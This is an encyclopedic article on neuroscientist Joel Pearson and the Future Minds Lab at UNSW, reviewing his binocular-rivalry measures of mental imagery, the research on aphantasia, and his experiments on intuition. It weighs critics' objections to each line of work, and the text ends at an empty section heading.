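# Joel Pearson: Cognitive Neuroscientist and Founder of the Future Minds Lab at UNSW Sydney

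## From art school to a laboratory at UNSW

Joel Pearson is an Australian psychologist and neuroscientist who studies experiences that only the person having them can observe, such as mental images, hallucinations and hunches. He is professor of cognitive neuroscience at UNSW Sydney (the University of New South Wales), where he founded and directs the Future Minds Lab. Cognitive neuroscience is the study of how brain activity gives rise to perception, memory and thought. Pearson's reputation in the field comes mainly from experiments that measure these private experiences.

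People outside the field have most likely heard of Pearson through aphantasia, the inability to voluntarily form mental images. He was the guest on "When your 'mind's eye' is blank" (2026), an episode of the podcast *Speaking of Psychology*. Australians may also know him as the host of *The Brain Box* on ABC Sydney radio or from his 2024 book on intuition. Since ChatGPT's release, he has spoken widely about AI as a "neurofuturist" with a post at the UNSW AI Institute.

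### Three terms, and a problem of measurement

Mental imagery is sensory experience without a matching stimulus, such as seeing a beach with closed eyes or hearing a tune in one's head. It can be involuntary. In *Mental Imagery*, Pearson, Naselaris and colleagues (2015) give the example of a person who keeps reliving, in sight and sound, the moment a car hit a child. Most of the research, including Pearson's, concerns visual imagery.

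Some people cannot form mental images. When asked to imagine a beach, they know what a beach is, but no picture comes. "It's just blank", as Pearson put it in UNSW's *Mind blindness decoded* (2025). Francis Galton described such people in 1880, and the neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues at the University of Exeter coined the word aphantasia for this in 2015. By then, Pearson had been working on imagery for about a decade.

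Researchers can study mental imagery by asking people what they see, but two people may both call an image vivid and mean different things, and no third person can look inside and compare. Pearson and colleagues attribute the long neglect of imagery partly to this privacy and partly to behaviourism, which held that psychology should study observable behaviour and leave internal representations alone. (Their review places the rise of behaviourism in the second half of the twentieth century, which is late, since John B. Watson published its manifesto in 1913.) Attention and short-term visual memory, which were easier to test, drew far more research. In *Mental imagery*, Pearson and Kosslyn (2013) attribute the later revival of interest partly to new neuroscientific methods and partly to other objective tests of what they called an "inherently internal and private process". Both accounts come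 from people who built some of those tests, though the difficulty they describe is real.

Pearson's main tool for getting round it is binocular rivalry. When a person's left eye is shown one picture, say vertical stripes, and the right eye another, say horizontal stripes, the person usually sees each picture in turn for a few seconds rather than a blend. Researchers can set this up with a mirror stereoscope, a device that sends a separate image to each eye. The pictures never change, so the switching has to come from the viewer's visual system. Blake and Logothetis (2002) reviewed the evidence and favoured the view that rivalry is a series of processes at several levels of that system. Earlier theorists had looked for a single place where one picture becomes dominant.

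The competition between the two pictures is so evenly balanced that a slight influence beforehand can decide which one a person sees first. If imagining a picture has that effect, an experimenter can measure imagery by counting how often people first see the picture they imagined. Pearson published an experiment based on this idea in 2008.

### Architecture, film and a quick doctorate

He came to that experiment indirectly, though published accounts differ on how indirect his route was. The fullest account is his own, in an interview for Money magazine's *He spent 20 years studying the mind then AI changed everything*. At a small alternative school, he spent his time in either the art room or the science lab. He enrolled in architecture, which seemed to combine the two, then travelled alone through Europe for six months. He went on to a science degree, then fine arts and filmmaking, and finally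 returned to science because he was fascinated by consciousness.

Most of his biographies shorten this to two steps, with art and filmmaking at Sydney's College of Fine Arts, a part of UNSW, followed by science. Copernicus Festival's *Joel Pearson* is unusual in naming Macquarie University, also in Sydney, as the place where he studied psychology. It is unclear whether that was the science degree mentioned in the interview or a later one, and none of these accounts gives dates for his student years. The agreement among so many of them doesn't help much, because the line about his turning from art to the "scientific mysteries of human consciousness" recurs almost word for word, from The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, to TEDxSydney's *Neuro Futurist*. Most likely, Pearson supplied a single text that organisers adapted.

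Pearson's career is better documented from his doctorate onwards. He took it at the University of Sydney, where he worked on visual perception with the vision scientist Colin Clifford. UNSW's *Select Publications* includes nine journal papers that the two wrote together between 2003 and 2005, most of them with other co-authors. The early papers are about how people perceive colour, orientation and motion, and from 2004 the main subject is rivalry. One 2005 paper reported that the visual system habituates to a pattern after normal viewing, whereas in rivalry an earlier view primes the next one. Another from that year reported that the picture a person is not seeing during rivalry still alters their vision. In his later work on intuition, Pearson returned to the possibility that information outside awareness still has effects.

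Pearson told Money magazine that he "ripped through" his doctorate in two years, "a record at the time", without saying whose record. His nine papers in three years are consistent with fast progress but don't prove the claim, since papers come out months or years after the work and he may have begun some of this work before he enrolled.

His profile at The Conversation gives 2007 as the year of the degree. That looks slightly late, because he published a study that year with Duje Tadin and Randolph Blake, and Blake was one of the two scientists he worked with after Sydney. Universities often confer a degree well after the student finishes the research, which would explain the overlap.

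### Vanderbilt and the William James Prize

Pearson did his postdoctoral research at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, Tennessee. His senior colleagues there were Blake, an authority on binocular rivalry, and Frank Tong, who had moved from Princeton in 2004 and studied the brain basis of visual awareness. With Blake and Tadin, Pearson tested how rivalry changes under transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held near the head sends magnetic pulses into the brain and briefly changes its activity. With Jan Brascamp, he wrote a review of the memory traces that affect how people see an ambiguous picture the next time it appears. He wrote the 2008 imagery paper with both his mentors in vision science, Clifford from Sydney and Tong from Vanderbilt. RNZ's *Prof Joel Pearson how having mind blindness can affect emotions* dates the start of his imagery research to 2005, so he had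 probably had the idea for a while.

One academic database also lists a Toronto affiliation, but his biographies mention no post there, and the listing is probably a mix-up with somebody else. Such errors are easy to make with his surname. Neurotree's *Joel Pearson*, an entry in an online family tree of scientists, correctly places him at Vanderbilt but credits him with 500 "high-probability" publications, including papers on retinal tumours and on seaweed as a treatment for obesity.

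In 2009, soon after his doctorate, Pearson received the William James Prize, a respected early-career award. The Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC) gives it each year for one outstanding published work by a student or recent graduate. An older ASSC notice set the limit at five years after the doctorate, and the current terms allow seven. Several of his biographies overstate the prize by describing it as an award for the greatest scientific contribution to understanding consciousness. In 2015 it went to Alexandra Vlassova for a paper on unconscious information and decisions that she had written with Pearson, by then the senior partner, and the psychologist Chris Donkin.

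### The fellowships behind the research

Pearson returned to Sydney in 2009 as a senior lecturer at UNSW and a fellow of the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), Australia's main funder of medical research. A grant record for 2013 to 2016 lists him as an associate professor. He was a full professor by September 2019.

His research has depended on fellowships to an unusual degree. An ordinary project grant pays for the equipment, volunteers and assistant's wages needed for one study or a set of them. A fellowship typically covers some or all of the scientist's salary, so that the university can release them from teaching. NHMRC's *Investigator Grant applications approved for funding commencing in 2027* describes the present scheme, which combines a salary with a five-year research package. Fellowships and research support used to be separate, so a fellow in Pearson's position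 also had to win money for experiments.

UNSW credits him with twelve years of NHMRC fellowship support, which would run to 2021 if counted from 2009. Semi Permanent's *Joel Pearson*, a speaker biography from a design festival held in August 2021, is consistent with this, as it still lists him as an NHMRC fellow. In 2022 he won a Future Fellowship from the Australian Research Council (ARC), a four-year award for mid-career researchers.

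The change of funder matters because the two councils fund different kinds of research. The ARC supports every discipline except medicine (Australian Government, 2025). Imagery research can fit either council's remit, and Pearson has sought funding for it from both. He presented it to the NHMRC as a route to treatment. Research Data Australia's *Fighting mental disorders* records a Career Development Fellowship of A$415,218 for 2013 to 2016, which aimed to weaken traumatic images and to strengthen the images that patients use in cognitive therapy.

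The ARC funded Pearson to study imagery as a question about how the mind works. Research Data Australia's *Discovery Projects* lists a 2014 to 2017 grant that he led, with Tadin as partner, on visual working memory, the ability to hold a sight in mind for a few seconds. People can hold only a little, and not very precisely. Pearson proposed that these limits come from mental imagery. The summary states confidently, as grant applications often do, that the project "will show" this, but it was written before the experiments were run.

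The Future Fellowship was the largest of these awards. UNSW (2022) reported it as A$1,080,935, out of more than A$13 million for fourteen researchers at the university. Pearson planned to measure imagery physiologically, without relying on self-reports, to use brain scans to find its mechanisms, and to test whether it biases memory and financial decisions. The volunteers would come from the two extremes, people with aphantasia and people with hyperphantasia, whose mental images are exceptionally vivid.

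### From the Pearson Lab to the Future Minds Lab

Pearson's group at UNSW was at first named after him. *Joel Pearson*, an editor's profile at the scientific journal PeerJ, describes a conventional vision and memory laboratory that studied human volunteers using behavioural tests, TMS and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity.

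While Pearson was still an associate professor, the Pearson Lab was advising companies, artists and designers on brain science alongside its research, according to World Science Festival Brisbane's *Joel Pearson*. He had also founded the UNSW Science of Innovation Lab to study what makes people innovative or entrepreneurial and whether training can make them more so.

The Future Minds Lab brought the two strands together. Its founding date is unclear. On 10 September 2019 Pearson gave a lunchtime talk at the UNSW Business School to introduce what UNSW's notice, *Future Minds Lab, Who Are We And What Are We Doing*, calls "the new lab". The Semi Permanent biography, however, describes the lab as "celebrating a decade in 2019", which is only possible if one counts from Pearson's arrival at UNSW and treats the earlier groups as the same lab under other names. The Future Minds Lab itself more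 likely dates from 2019 or shortly before. The notice also describes it as an "S25 funded" centre, presumably a reference to UNSW's 2025 Strategy.

The lab's stated purpose was to apply psychology and neuroscience to innovation, work and education. Pearson called it a "full-stack lab", borrowing a programmers' term for someone who handles every layer of a product, because the same people would do both fundamental research and agency-style work for clients. He therefore recruited from art and architecture as well as psychology, medicine and computer science.

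The laboratory's scientific core is easiest to identify from Pearson's co-authors. Rebecca Keogh has been the most constant of them on imagery, from the laboratory's first aphantasia study in 2017 to work on psychedelic therapies in 2025. Roger Koenig-Robert worked with him on reading the contents of thoughts from brain scans, and Marcus Wicken on imagery and fear. Lachlan Kay wrote an honours thesis at UNSW on the pupil of the eye as a marker of imagery and went on to doctoral research on aphantasia. He joined an ageing research group in Sydney as a research assistant in 2026, according to NeuRA's page on the group, *Professor Kaarin Anstey*.

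As part of the applied programme, Pearson worked with several others on a series of studies of motivation and learning in school science, including one that used body sensors to track students' engagement in real time. In a 2016 paper with Elise Payzan-LeNestour, a finance researcher, he reported an after-effect in the perception of risk, similar to those long known in vision.

### MindX and Agile Science

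Pearson spun MindX out of the laboratory as a consultancy to do research for advertising and marketing. The 2021 Semi Permanent biography lists Google, Macquarie Bank, Lexus, Pixar, Samsung and the New South Wales Department of Education among MindX's clients. The list is evidence of demand, but it gives little indication of whether the advice worked.

Pearson's current UNSW profile lists Google, Macquarie, Lexus and Pixar among the companies that have engaged him to prepare their leaders for "AI-driven transformation". All four were already clients in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, when MindX was offering data on how people's minds work for use in creative and business projects. They may have come back for advice on AI, or somebody may have updated the description of the work and kept the names.

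The 2021 biography lists Agile Science as the third thing Pearson founded, after the laboratory and MindX, but describes it as a method for making and reporting discoveries. It is modelled on the "Lean Startup", a school of business advice in which a company releases a rough product early and revises it quickly. Pearson reasons that the most surprising findings tend to be accidents, so a laboratory should run many quick pilot studies and follow up on whatever they find.

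This is a sensible way to find things, but a laboratory that runs twenty small pilots on effects that don't exist should expect about one to look like a success by chance, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the other nineteen go unpublished, readers cannot tell that this has happened. Psychologists were arguing about this problem when Pearson presented his new lab in 2019, and the seminar series that hosted him included talks on the credibility crisis in business science and on hypothesising after the results are known. The usual remedy is to publish the failed pilots and repeat the promising one on new volunteers, with the analysis written down beforehand.

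## Measuring mental imagery and aphantasia

The rivalry test of imagery began as a pilot study with one participant, Pearson himself. According to Scientific American, he wondered what would happen if he imagined only the green lines, or only the red ones, before a binocular rivalry display came on. When he tried it, what he imagined influenced what he saw. Researchers, including some in other laboratories, have since spent years repeating the test and adding controls.

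### The 2008 experiments

Pearson, Clifford and Tong (2008), in *The Functional Impact of Mental Imagery on Conscious Perception*, used two gratings, which are patches of parallel stripes. The left eye got green vertical stripes and the right eye red horizontal ones. Many people have one eye that tends to win, so the experimenters first adjusted the strength of the patterns for each person to even things out. In the version closest to the one now in use, a trial went as follows:

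1. A random cue told the person which of the two patterns to imagine.
2. The person imagined it for four seconds, with no pattern on the screen.
3. Three seconds later, both patterns appeared briefly, one to each eye.
4. The person reported which pattern they had seen.

People saw the pattern they had imagined 74% of the time, compared with about half the time if imagining made no difference. The effect shrank when the experimenters tilted both rivalry patterns away from the imagined angle, and it disappeared when they showed the patterns in a different part of the visual field. If merely thinking "green" had caused the effect, tilting the patterns should not have weakened it, because the tilt didn't change the green pattern's color.

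Another experiment tested whether imagery could change which pattern people see when a rivalry display is repeated. When the same display returns every ten seconds or so, people see the pattern they saw last time about 80% of the time. Imagining the other pattern between displays lowered that figure considerably. The effect grew with longer imagining, up to 15 seconds, and outlasted a five-second letter-spotting task that kept people from holding on to the image. Looking at a faint real pattern had a similar effect. Each experiment had only four to seven participants, which is common in vision research, where each person does many trials, but samples this small can't show how imagery varies across a population.

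### Why the experimenters turned up the light

A sceptic could easily explain these results in two ways. Participants know which pattern they are supposed to imagine, so they may lean towards reporting it. Or "imagining green stripes" may just mean paying attention to green stripes, which also influences rivalry.

Pearson and colleagues tested both ideas by lighting up the background while people imagined a pattern. The instructions stayed the same, so a wish to please the experimenter should have biased the answers as much as before. But imagining had no detectable effect once the background was as bright as the patterns. When people instead attended to one of two overlapping patterns, the bias remained at every level of brightness. It also reached full strength within a second, whereas the effect of imagery built up slowly. The most likely reason for the difference is that a mental image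 and light from the screen compete for the same early visual areas.

Only four people took part in that test. Sherwood and Pearson (2010) repeated it with thirteen psychology students in *Closing the Mind's Eye*. The students saw the imagined pattern on 63% of trials in the dark and on about 55% with a lit background, and the lower figure was not reliably above chance. In a separate group, light that came on only between trials made no difference. The experimenters had left out nine volunteers who showed no priming in the dark, which was reasonable in a study of what weakens imagery but makes the 63% too high as an estimate for students in general.

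Most versions of the task also include mock trials, in which the display imitates rivalry but has a correct answer. Researchers can use these trials to detect participants who just repeat the cue.

### From a run of trials to a score

The priming score is the share of trials in which the person saw the pattern they had imagined. Sometimes rivalry produces a patchwork of both patterns, and people press a third key for "mixed". The traditional method excludes those trials. If someone does 100 trials, of which 10 are mixed, 54 match the imagined pattern and 36 do not, the score is 54/90, or 60%.

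A score like this might be unrelated to what the person experiences. In *Evaluating the Mind's Eye*, Pearson, Rademaker and Tong (2011) therefore had people rate the vividness of each image just before the rivalry display. People were more likely to see the pattern they had imagined after a high rating than after a low one. Those who described their imagery as vivid on questionnaires also showed more priming over the whole study. On average, imagining a pattern did not bias responses in the mock trials.

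The trial-by-trial result is the more persuasive of the two because one person rating a series of images at least uses the same scale throughout.

Most of the later studies use the VVIQ, a questionnaire that the psychologist David Marks published in 1973. Respondents rate each of its 16 items from 1 to 5, so totals run from 16 (no image on any item) to 80. Researchers usually classify a score of 32 or below as aphantasia, though some use a stricter limit of 23.

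### Testing people who see nothing

Aphantasia came to attention through a man who had lost his mental imagery. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens in a Mind That Can't See Mental Images* (2024), Zeman scanned the brain of the patient, Jim Campbell, and found that his visual cortex became active when he saw pictures of famous people but not when he tried to imagine them. After *Discover* magazine covered the case, about twenty people wrote to Zeman to say they had never been able to visualise anything.

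The only evidence that people with aphantasia lacked mental images was their own word. They might have had images like everyone else's and been bad at noticing or describing them. *The blind mind* (Keogh and Pearson, 2018) tested this by giving the rivalry task to fifteen people who identified themselves as having aphantasia and had no experience of such experiments. Each did close to 100 trials, according to *Blind in the Mind*, a plain-language account in Neuroscience News. Their attempts to imagine had almost no effect on what they saw, which poor introspection alone would not explain. They also rated their object imagery (how things look) below average and their spatial imagery (where things are) above average. *Revisiting the blind mind*, a 2024 update by Keogh and Pearson, reported the same lack of priming in more than fifty people with aphantasia.

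Researchers at the University of Bonn got a similar result without Pearson. Monzel, Leelaarporn and colleagues (2024), in *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia*, used the task to check their two groups before a study of memory. The 16 controls had an average priming score of 61.3%, and the 14 people with aphantasia averaged 52.6%, which was not significantly different from chance. The groups' scores overlapped considerably, since the standard deviation among controls (13 points) was larger than the difference between the two averages (8.7 points). The VVIQ separated the groups much more clearly, with average scores of about 63 for controls and 17 for people with aphantasia, partly because researchers use low VVIQ scores to identify aphantasia.

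Pearson's laboratory has also looked for bodily signs of imagery. Fear makes people sweat slightly, which makes the skin conduct electricity better. Wicken, Keogh and Pearson measured this in 2021 while people read frightening stories. *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction* (Monzel, Agren and colleagues, 2025) summarises the study as finding that people with aphantasia responded less than controls to the stories but just as much to frightening pictures. Their response to the pictures makes it unlikely that they are simply less emotional. Frightening stories seem to produce a bodily response partly because readers picture what they describe.

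Monzel and colleagues tested whether therapies based on imagining feared things could work without imagery. They used electric shocks to make people afraid of a picture of either a Christmas bauble or a banana box, then had them repeatedly imagine the object without shocks. One group of 30 had aphantasia. A second group of 30 had normal imagery and kept their eyes closed, while a third stared at a bright screen to disrupt their imagery, a method taken from Sherwood and Pearson. The fear faded in all three groups. This is evidence against the idea that patients need to see the feared thing in their minds, although unlearning a lab-induced fear in an afternoon is very different from recovering from trauma.

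Pupil size is another bodily measure of imagery. Pupils narrow in bright light, and most people's also narrow slightly when they imagine something bright. Kay, Keogh and colleagues (2022), in *The pupillary light response as a physiological index of aphantasia*, showed people a picture, then had them imagine it, and tracked their pupils. People with aphantasia had a much weaker response to imagined brightness, or none. Few people can narrow their pupils on request, so a wish to please is a less likely explanation for this response than for a key press. The pupil response also correlated with the rivalry priming score, which is reassuring because the two measures are otherwise so different.

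*Attention driven phantom vision* (Keogh and Pearson, 2021) returned to the distinction between imagery and attention. An attentional template is what people hold in mind while waiting for a known target to appear. People with aphantasia could use attention to bias rivalry in the ordinary way, but they showed no sign of templates. This fits the 2008 finding that imagery and attention are separable, and suggests that looking out for something may involve a faint image of it.

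### What to do with an undecided trial

The ten mixed trials barely affect the score in the example with 54 matches, but mixed trials matter a great deal when there are many of them. In *Why indecisive trials matter*, Monzel, Scholz and colleagues, including Pearson (2025), proposed keeping every mixed trial and counting it as half a match, because it is informative that neither pattern dominated. The score in the example then becomes (54 + 5)/100, or 59%.

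Suppose a participant completes 32 trials, of which 20 are mixed, 9 are matches and 3 are mismatches. The old formula gives 9/12, or 75%, which suggests very strong imagery but is based on only 12 trials. The new formula gives (9 + 10)/32, or about 59%. Pearson's earlier studies avoided such cases by excluding anyone with more than 20% mixed trials. In the 2025 dataset of 111 people, 38 of them with aphantasia, that rule would have removed about two-fifths of the sample.

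The new score predicted VVIQ answers better, accounting for 9.3% of the variation between people instead of 5.6%, though the two formulas did equally well where people had given plenty of clear answers. The authors had changed the formula partly because they thought people with aphantasia might see more mixed displays, having no mental image to favour one pattern, but the rates were similar (22% and 19%). People with aphantasia did more often see the same pattern as on the previous trial. The 2008 experiments had found the same tendency, and people with aphantasia have no mental imagery to disrupt it.

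Bouyer, Schwarzkopf and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Objective priming from pre-imagining inputs before binocular rivalry presentations* (2025). They used a version of the task that Pearson had developed with Shuai Chang, in which people have to detect a small probe within the display, so each answer is objectively right or wrong. Performance on the task did not predict how vivid people said their imagery was. Bouyer and colleagues accept that imagining affects rivalry, but doubt that the size of the effect shows how vivid a person's images are.

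Monzel and colleagues replied by pooling the studies Bouyer's group had listed. The correlation between self-rated imagery and the ordinary priming score was 0.29, or 0.23 without the 2011 study, which had the strongest result. They also pointed out that Bouyer's sample included no one with aphantasia.

That second point is fair, but it is a large concession. In their own data, even their best version of the score was unrelated to the VVIQ within the aphantasia group, and the relation among everyone else just missed significance. The task is therefore good at distinguishing a group with imagery from a group without it, but not at ranking people who have some. The authors say it can't yet classify an individual. Noise is part of the problem. Wagner and Monzel (2023), in *Measuring imagery strength in schizophrenia*, split each person's 32 trials in half and found that the two halves correlated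 at only 0.33. Scores this unreliable cannot correlate strongly with a questionnaire. Timing may matter too. *Visual imagination can influence visual perception* (2024), which used other ambiguous figures, raises the possibility that some people with vivid imagery score near chance only because the imagining period was the wrong length for them.

Some of the old worry about reporting bias also remains. Mock trials have obvious answers, so someone who favours the imagined pattern only when unsure would pass them all. Monzel and colleagues concede this and rely instead on the bright background, which is still the best argument that the effect is visual.

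### Missing images or unconscious ones?

People with aphantasia report no mental images, but their brains may still form images that never reach awareness. The philosopher Bence Nanay has made the fullest case for this in *Unconscious mental imagery* (2020). He defines imagery as processing in the early visual areas (or those of another sense) that sensory input does not directly trigger. Perception can be unconscious, as when a picture flashes by too fast to notice but still affects behaviour, so Nanay argues that it would be arbitrary to insist that imagery can't be. In many classic imagery experiments, researchers didn't ask people about their experience. They inferred mental rotation from how long people took to decide whether two shapes matched.

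Nanay also cites Pearson's 2015 review in support, quoting its definition of imagery as "representations … of sensory information". Monzel and colleagues quote the definition in full, including the words Nanay omits, "and the accompanying experience". The omission matters, although Nanay's argument can rest on his own definition.

His best experimental evidence comes from Pearson's laboratory. Participants saw a phrase such as "red apple" and had to avoid imagining it for seven seconds, pressing a button if an image came anyway. The avoided object still seemed to influence what they saw in the rivalry display that followed. But this evidence creates a problem for the claim about aphantasia, because if unconscious images can bias rivalry, people with aphantasia who have them should show priming, and as a group they show almost none. Similarly, in a different priming test from 2025 by Purkart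 and colleagues, people with total aphantasia showed no automatic visual priming, while people with dim imagery showed a little, according to Aphantasia Network.

The strongest evidence on the other side is *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a brain-scanning study that Pearson wrote with colleagues in China. The researchers scanned 14 people with aphantasia and 18 controls while they looked at coloured striped patterns or tried to imagine them, then trained a decoder, a program that learns to tell from brain activity which pattern a person has in mind. The decoder worked on activity in the primary visual cortex of people with aphantasia, even though they reported seeing little or nothing. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia* reports that the researchers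 also had controls imagine clear and blurry patterns and found similar effort and brain activity for both, which makes lack of effort a less likely explanation for the difference between the groups.

Pearson concluded that people with aphantasia "actually do seem to have images of a sort", but that these images are too weak or distorted to become conscious or to show up in his usual tests. He told UNSW, "It's like their brain is doing the math but skipping the final step".

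The dispute is about a second result from the same scans. In controls, a decoder trained on seen patterns could also identify imagined ones, as one would expect if imagining a pattern resembles seeing it. In people with aphantasia, this cross-decoding failed. The activity in their visual cortex when they tried to imagine green stripes did not resemble the activity when they saw them.

Blomkvist (2025), in *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia*, argues that this leaves the idea of unconscious imagery in an awkward position. Either the signal does not represent what perception represents, or it does so in a different format. Unconscious imagery was supposed to explain how people with aphantasia manage visual memory tasks, and it could do that only by being like a picture of the thing they have to remember. Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex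 challenges unconscious imagery*, come to a firmer conclusion: without the perception-like pattern, researchers should not call the signal imagery at all. (Scholz and Monzel wrote the scoring paper with Pearson in the same year, so the disagreement seems to be a friendly one.)

The critics have the stronger argument. A decoder needs only a consistent difference between two states, and that difference need not resemble an image. Signals from higher brain areas often raise or lower activity in early visual cortex without producing an image there, so thinking the words "green vertical" might leave a pattern that a decoder can detect. An earlier preprint of the study, Meng, Chang and colleagues' *Imageless imagery in aphantasia*, had "non-sensory imagery" in its subtitle, which is closer to what the data support than "images of a sort".

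None of this proves that everyone with aphantasia lacks unconscious imagery. The sample was small, cross-decoding can fail because the data are weak, and most people in the debate expect aphantasia to be several conditions. In *Aphantasia reimagined*, Phillips finds neither unconscious imagery nor a total lack of imagery a satisfying explanation, and suggests that researchers are wrong to put everyone on a single scale of vividness. People with aphantasia may lack images of how things look but still have good spatial imagery, which would explain why many do well on tasks such as mental rotation. Keogh and Pearson found tentative evidence of this in questionnaires in 2018.

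Pearson told UNSW that the next step was to find out why these representations do not become conscious. It would help to establish first what they represent, perhaps by asking people with aphantasia to repeat "green vertical" silently in the scanner without trying to picture anything. If a decoder trained on their attempts at imagery worked equally well on the silent repetition, there would be little reason to call the signal an image.

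## Testing intuition in the laboratory and explaining it to the public

Some years ago Pearson noticed that he occasionally got a strange feeling while reading the first paragraph or two of a scientific paper. He would note it and read on. He told the magazine Good Weekend that he was more likely to find something wrong with these papers, such as a missing control condition. Perhaps he looked harder for flaws once he suspected one. Still, he set out to study this kind of experience, in which people make a judgement before they know their reasons for it.

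### A definition with success built in

Pearson and his doctoral student Galang Lufityanto defined intuition as "the learned productive use of unconscious information for better decisions or ..." (quoted in Matson, 2024, *What is a 'gut feeling' and when should you listen to it?*).

The word "learned" separates intuition from instinct, which is innate. A baby screws up its face at a lemon without any practice. Pearson also excludes impulses and cravings, such as his urge to check his email. He sometimes tries to persuade himself that this urge is a hunch about an important message. Guessing differs from all of these because a guesser has no relevant information, conscious or unconscious. Someone guessing between left and right will be correct about half the time, however long they practise.

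The words "productive" and "better" are more awkward because they make intuition successful by definition. Pearson therefore needs another word, "misintuition", for hunches that mislead people. A person having a hunch can't tell whether it is intuition or misintuition. An experiment can, however, test whether people make better decisions by using information they are unaware of.

In 2016 Pearson told HuffPost that intuition must also involve emotion. The later definition doesn't mention emotion, but the requirement explains the design of his main experiment. In *The Intelligence of Intuition*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2024) instead requires experience, calling intuition "unconscious intelligence based on years of experience", as when a doctor senses at a glance that something is wrong with a patient. Pearson's volunteers were students with no such experience to draw on.

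### Moving dots and hidden pictures

Lufityanto, Chris Donkin and Pearson published the experiment in *Psychological Science* in 2016. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots. Most moved at random, but a few drifted together to the left or right, and participants had to say which way as quickly and accurately as possible. This usually takes a moment, because people have to see enough dots moving together before deciding.

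While the participants watched, the experimenters showed one eye an emotional picture and the other a bright, flashing pattern. This technique, continuous flash suppression, is a form of binocular rivalry in which the flashing pattern dominates and the person doesn't notice the picture. (Live Science's *The Science of Intuition* says the pictures went by too fast to see, which is a different technique.) Some pictures were pleasant, such as puppies and flowers, and others were unpleasant, such as snakes and guns.

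In the version HuffPost describes, an unpleasant picture always accompanied dots moving right and a pleasant one always accompanied dots moving left, so the type of picture indicated the correct answer. Nobody told the participants this. For comparison, the experimenters sometimes used scrambled pictures with no recognisable content.

People answered more accurately, faster and with more confidence when the pictures were intact. *Measuring Intuition*, a student's summary of the paper (Bingham, 2017), gives the gain in accuracy as about 3%, or about three more correct answers in every hundred if that means percentage points. Bingham lists samples of 16, 16, 16 and 22 people for the four experiments, and reports that the first excluded a third of its volunteers because they had not improved at the dot task. The result of that experiment therefore applies to people who are good at learning such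 tasks.

In the third and most informative experiment, the benefit disappeared when the experimenters changed which pictures went with which direction. The participants seem to have learned which direction each kind of picture went with. If emotional pictures had helped only by making people more alert, a picture of a snake should have helped whichever way the dots were moving.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers measured sweating through skin conductance. People sweated more in response to the emotional pictures, so their bodies were reacting to something they didn't report seeing. Pearson often explains intuition by saying that people detect such reactions through interoception, the perception of the body's internal state, and so feel the information in their gut or palms. The sweating doesn't establish this explanation. Pleasant and unpleasant pictures can both make people sweat,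 so sweating alone would be a poor guide to whether the dots were going left or right.

The effect of practice is less clear than news reports suggested. In his Sydney Writers' Festival lecture, *Joel Pearson on Intuition*, Pearson said that participants had to learn the difference between the pictures before they could use them. Live Science also reported that people improved over time. Yet Bingham says that the benefit was clearest before people had got used to the dots. Both may be right, since people need time to learn what the pictures mean but gain little from them once the dots are easy to read. Pearson also told Good Weekend that the pictures helped most when the decision was hard.

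### From the dot task to a nurse's hunch

The result is evidence for unconscious information only if people didn't see the pictures at all. Flash suppression is imperfect, and a glimpse of fur or a gun barrel could be enough to learn from. The scrambled pictures and the changed pairing don't rule this out, because someone who caught occasional glimpses would also do better with intact pictures and lose that advantage when the pairing changed. Much depends on how strictly the experimenters test awareness. Asking people whether they noticed anything will miss faint glimpses. A stricter test is to make them choose on each trial whether the hidden picture was pleasant or unpleasant, and see whether they beat chance.

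Other researchers have had mixed results with hidden emotional pictures. The psychology blog Replication Index (2021) describes its author's experiment, in which people briefly saw pictures of beautiful beaches or dirty toilets and then tried to pick out the one they had been shown. They could not do it from their feelings alone, but they could when the pictures stayed up for longer. *Unexpected arousal modulates the influence of sensory noise on confidence* tested how arousal affects confidence by showing 29 people a hidden disgusted or neutral face just before they made a judgement about moving dots. The faces were meant to change arousal, so the study doesn't test whether people can learn to use a hidden picture as a clue.

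No independent laboratory appears to have published a direct replication of the 2016 experiment. Pearson said that year that his team was studying why some people use intuition better than others, and would next test whether training helps. He now says that people who describe themselves as intuitive did much better on the task. Lufityanto (2020), in *Psychophysical measurement of intuition*, also links intuition to a person's preferred thinking style, and adds that it works best when relevant information is missing or the person is mentally exhausted. However, UNSW's list of Pearson's selected publications has no journal article with intuition in its title from 2018 to 2025, though it includes a 2018 paper on unconscious learning and a 2023 paper on training people out of a bias towards subliminal images.

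Even a perfect replication would not show whether the task measures intuition. Michael Shadlen, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, admired the design but told HuffPost, "I'm not so sure the study measures intuition". He and Pearson both think slower, everyday decisions have something in common with judging dots.

Pearson's participants, however, could not see the cue at all, which makes their situation very different from that of an experienced nurse who feels that a patient is about to deteriorate. The nurse can see the patient's grey skin and odd breathing but can't say which of them worried her. Pearson's own example of a restaurant that feels wrong, with its dirty floor, fake flowers and strange smell, is much more like the nurse's case than like the experiment.

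A doctoral study at Indiana University came closer to the nurse's situation. It gave senior nurses and nursing students a computerised clinical test, according to Engadget's *No, this device can’t 'enhance' your intuition* (2018). The senior nurses did better and had stronger skin responses. But the study defined intuitive decisions partly by those skin responses, so it assumed a connection between the two that needed testing.

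Ben Newell, a colleague of Pearson's in psychology at UNSW, doubts the broader view of the mind behind this work. Pearson compares the brain to an iceberg, with most of its information below the waterline of consciousness. In *Ben Newell on the Truth About Our Unconscious Minds*, Newell (2023) would turn the iceberg upside down. He accepts small, brief effects, such as recognising the word "butter" faster after seeing "bread", but says that more dramatic claims about unconscious influence have failed to replicate. He thinks intuition is just a faster way of responding to situations a person has met many times.

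Newell's view explains the nurse's case better. The 2016 result, if it holds up, is compatible with that view, since a gain of about 3% from a picture shown during the decision is a small, brief effect. It falls far short of showing that people have a vast store of hidden knowledge they can learn to use.

### When experts can trust a hunch

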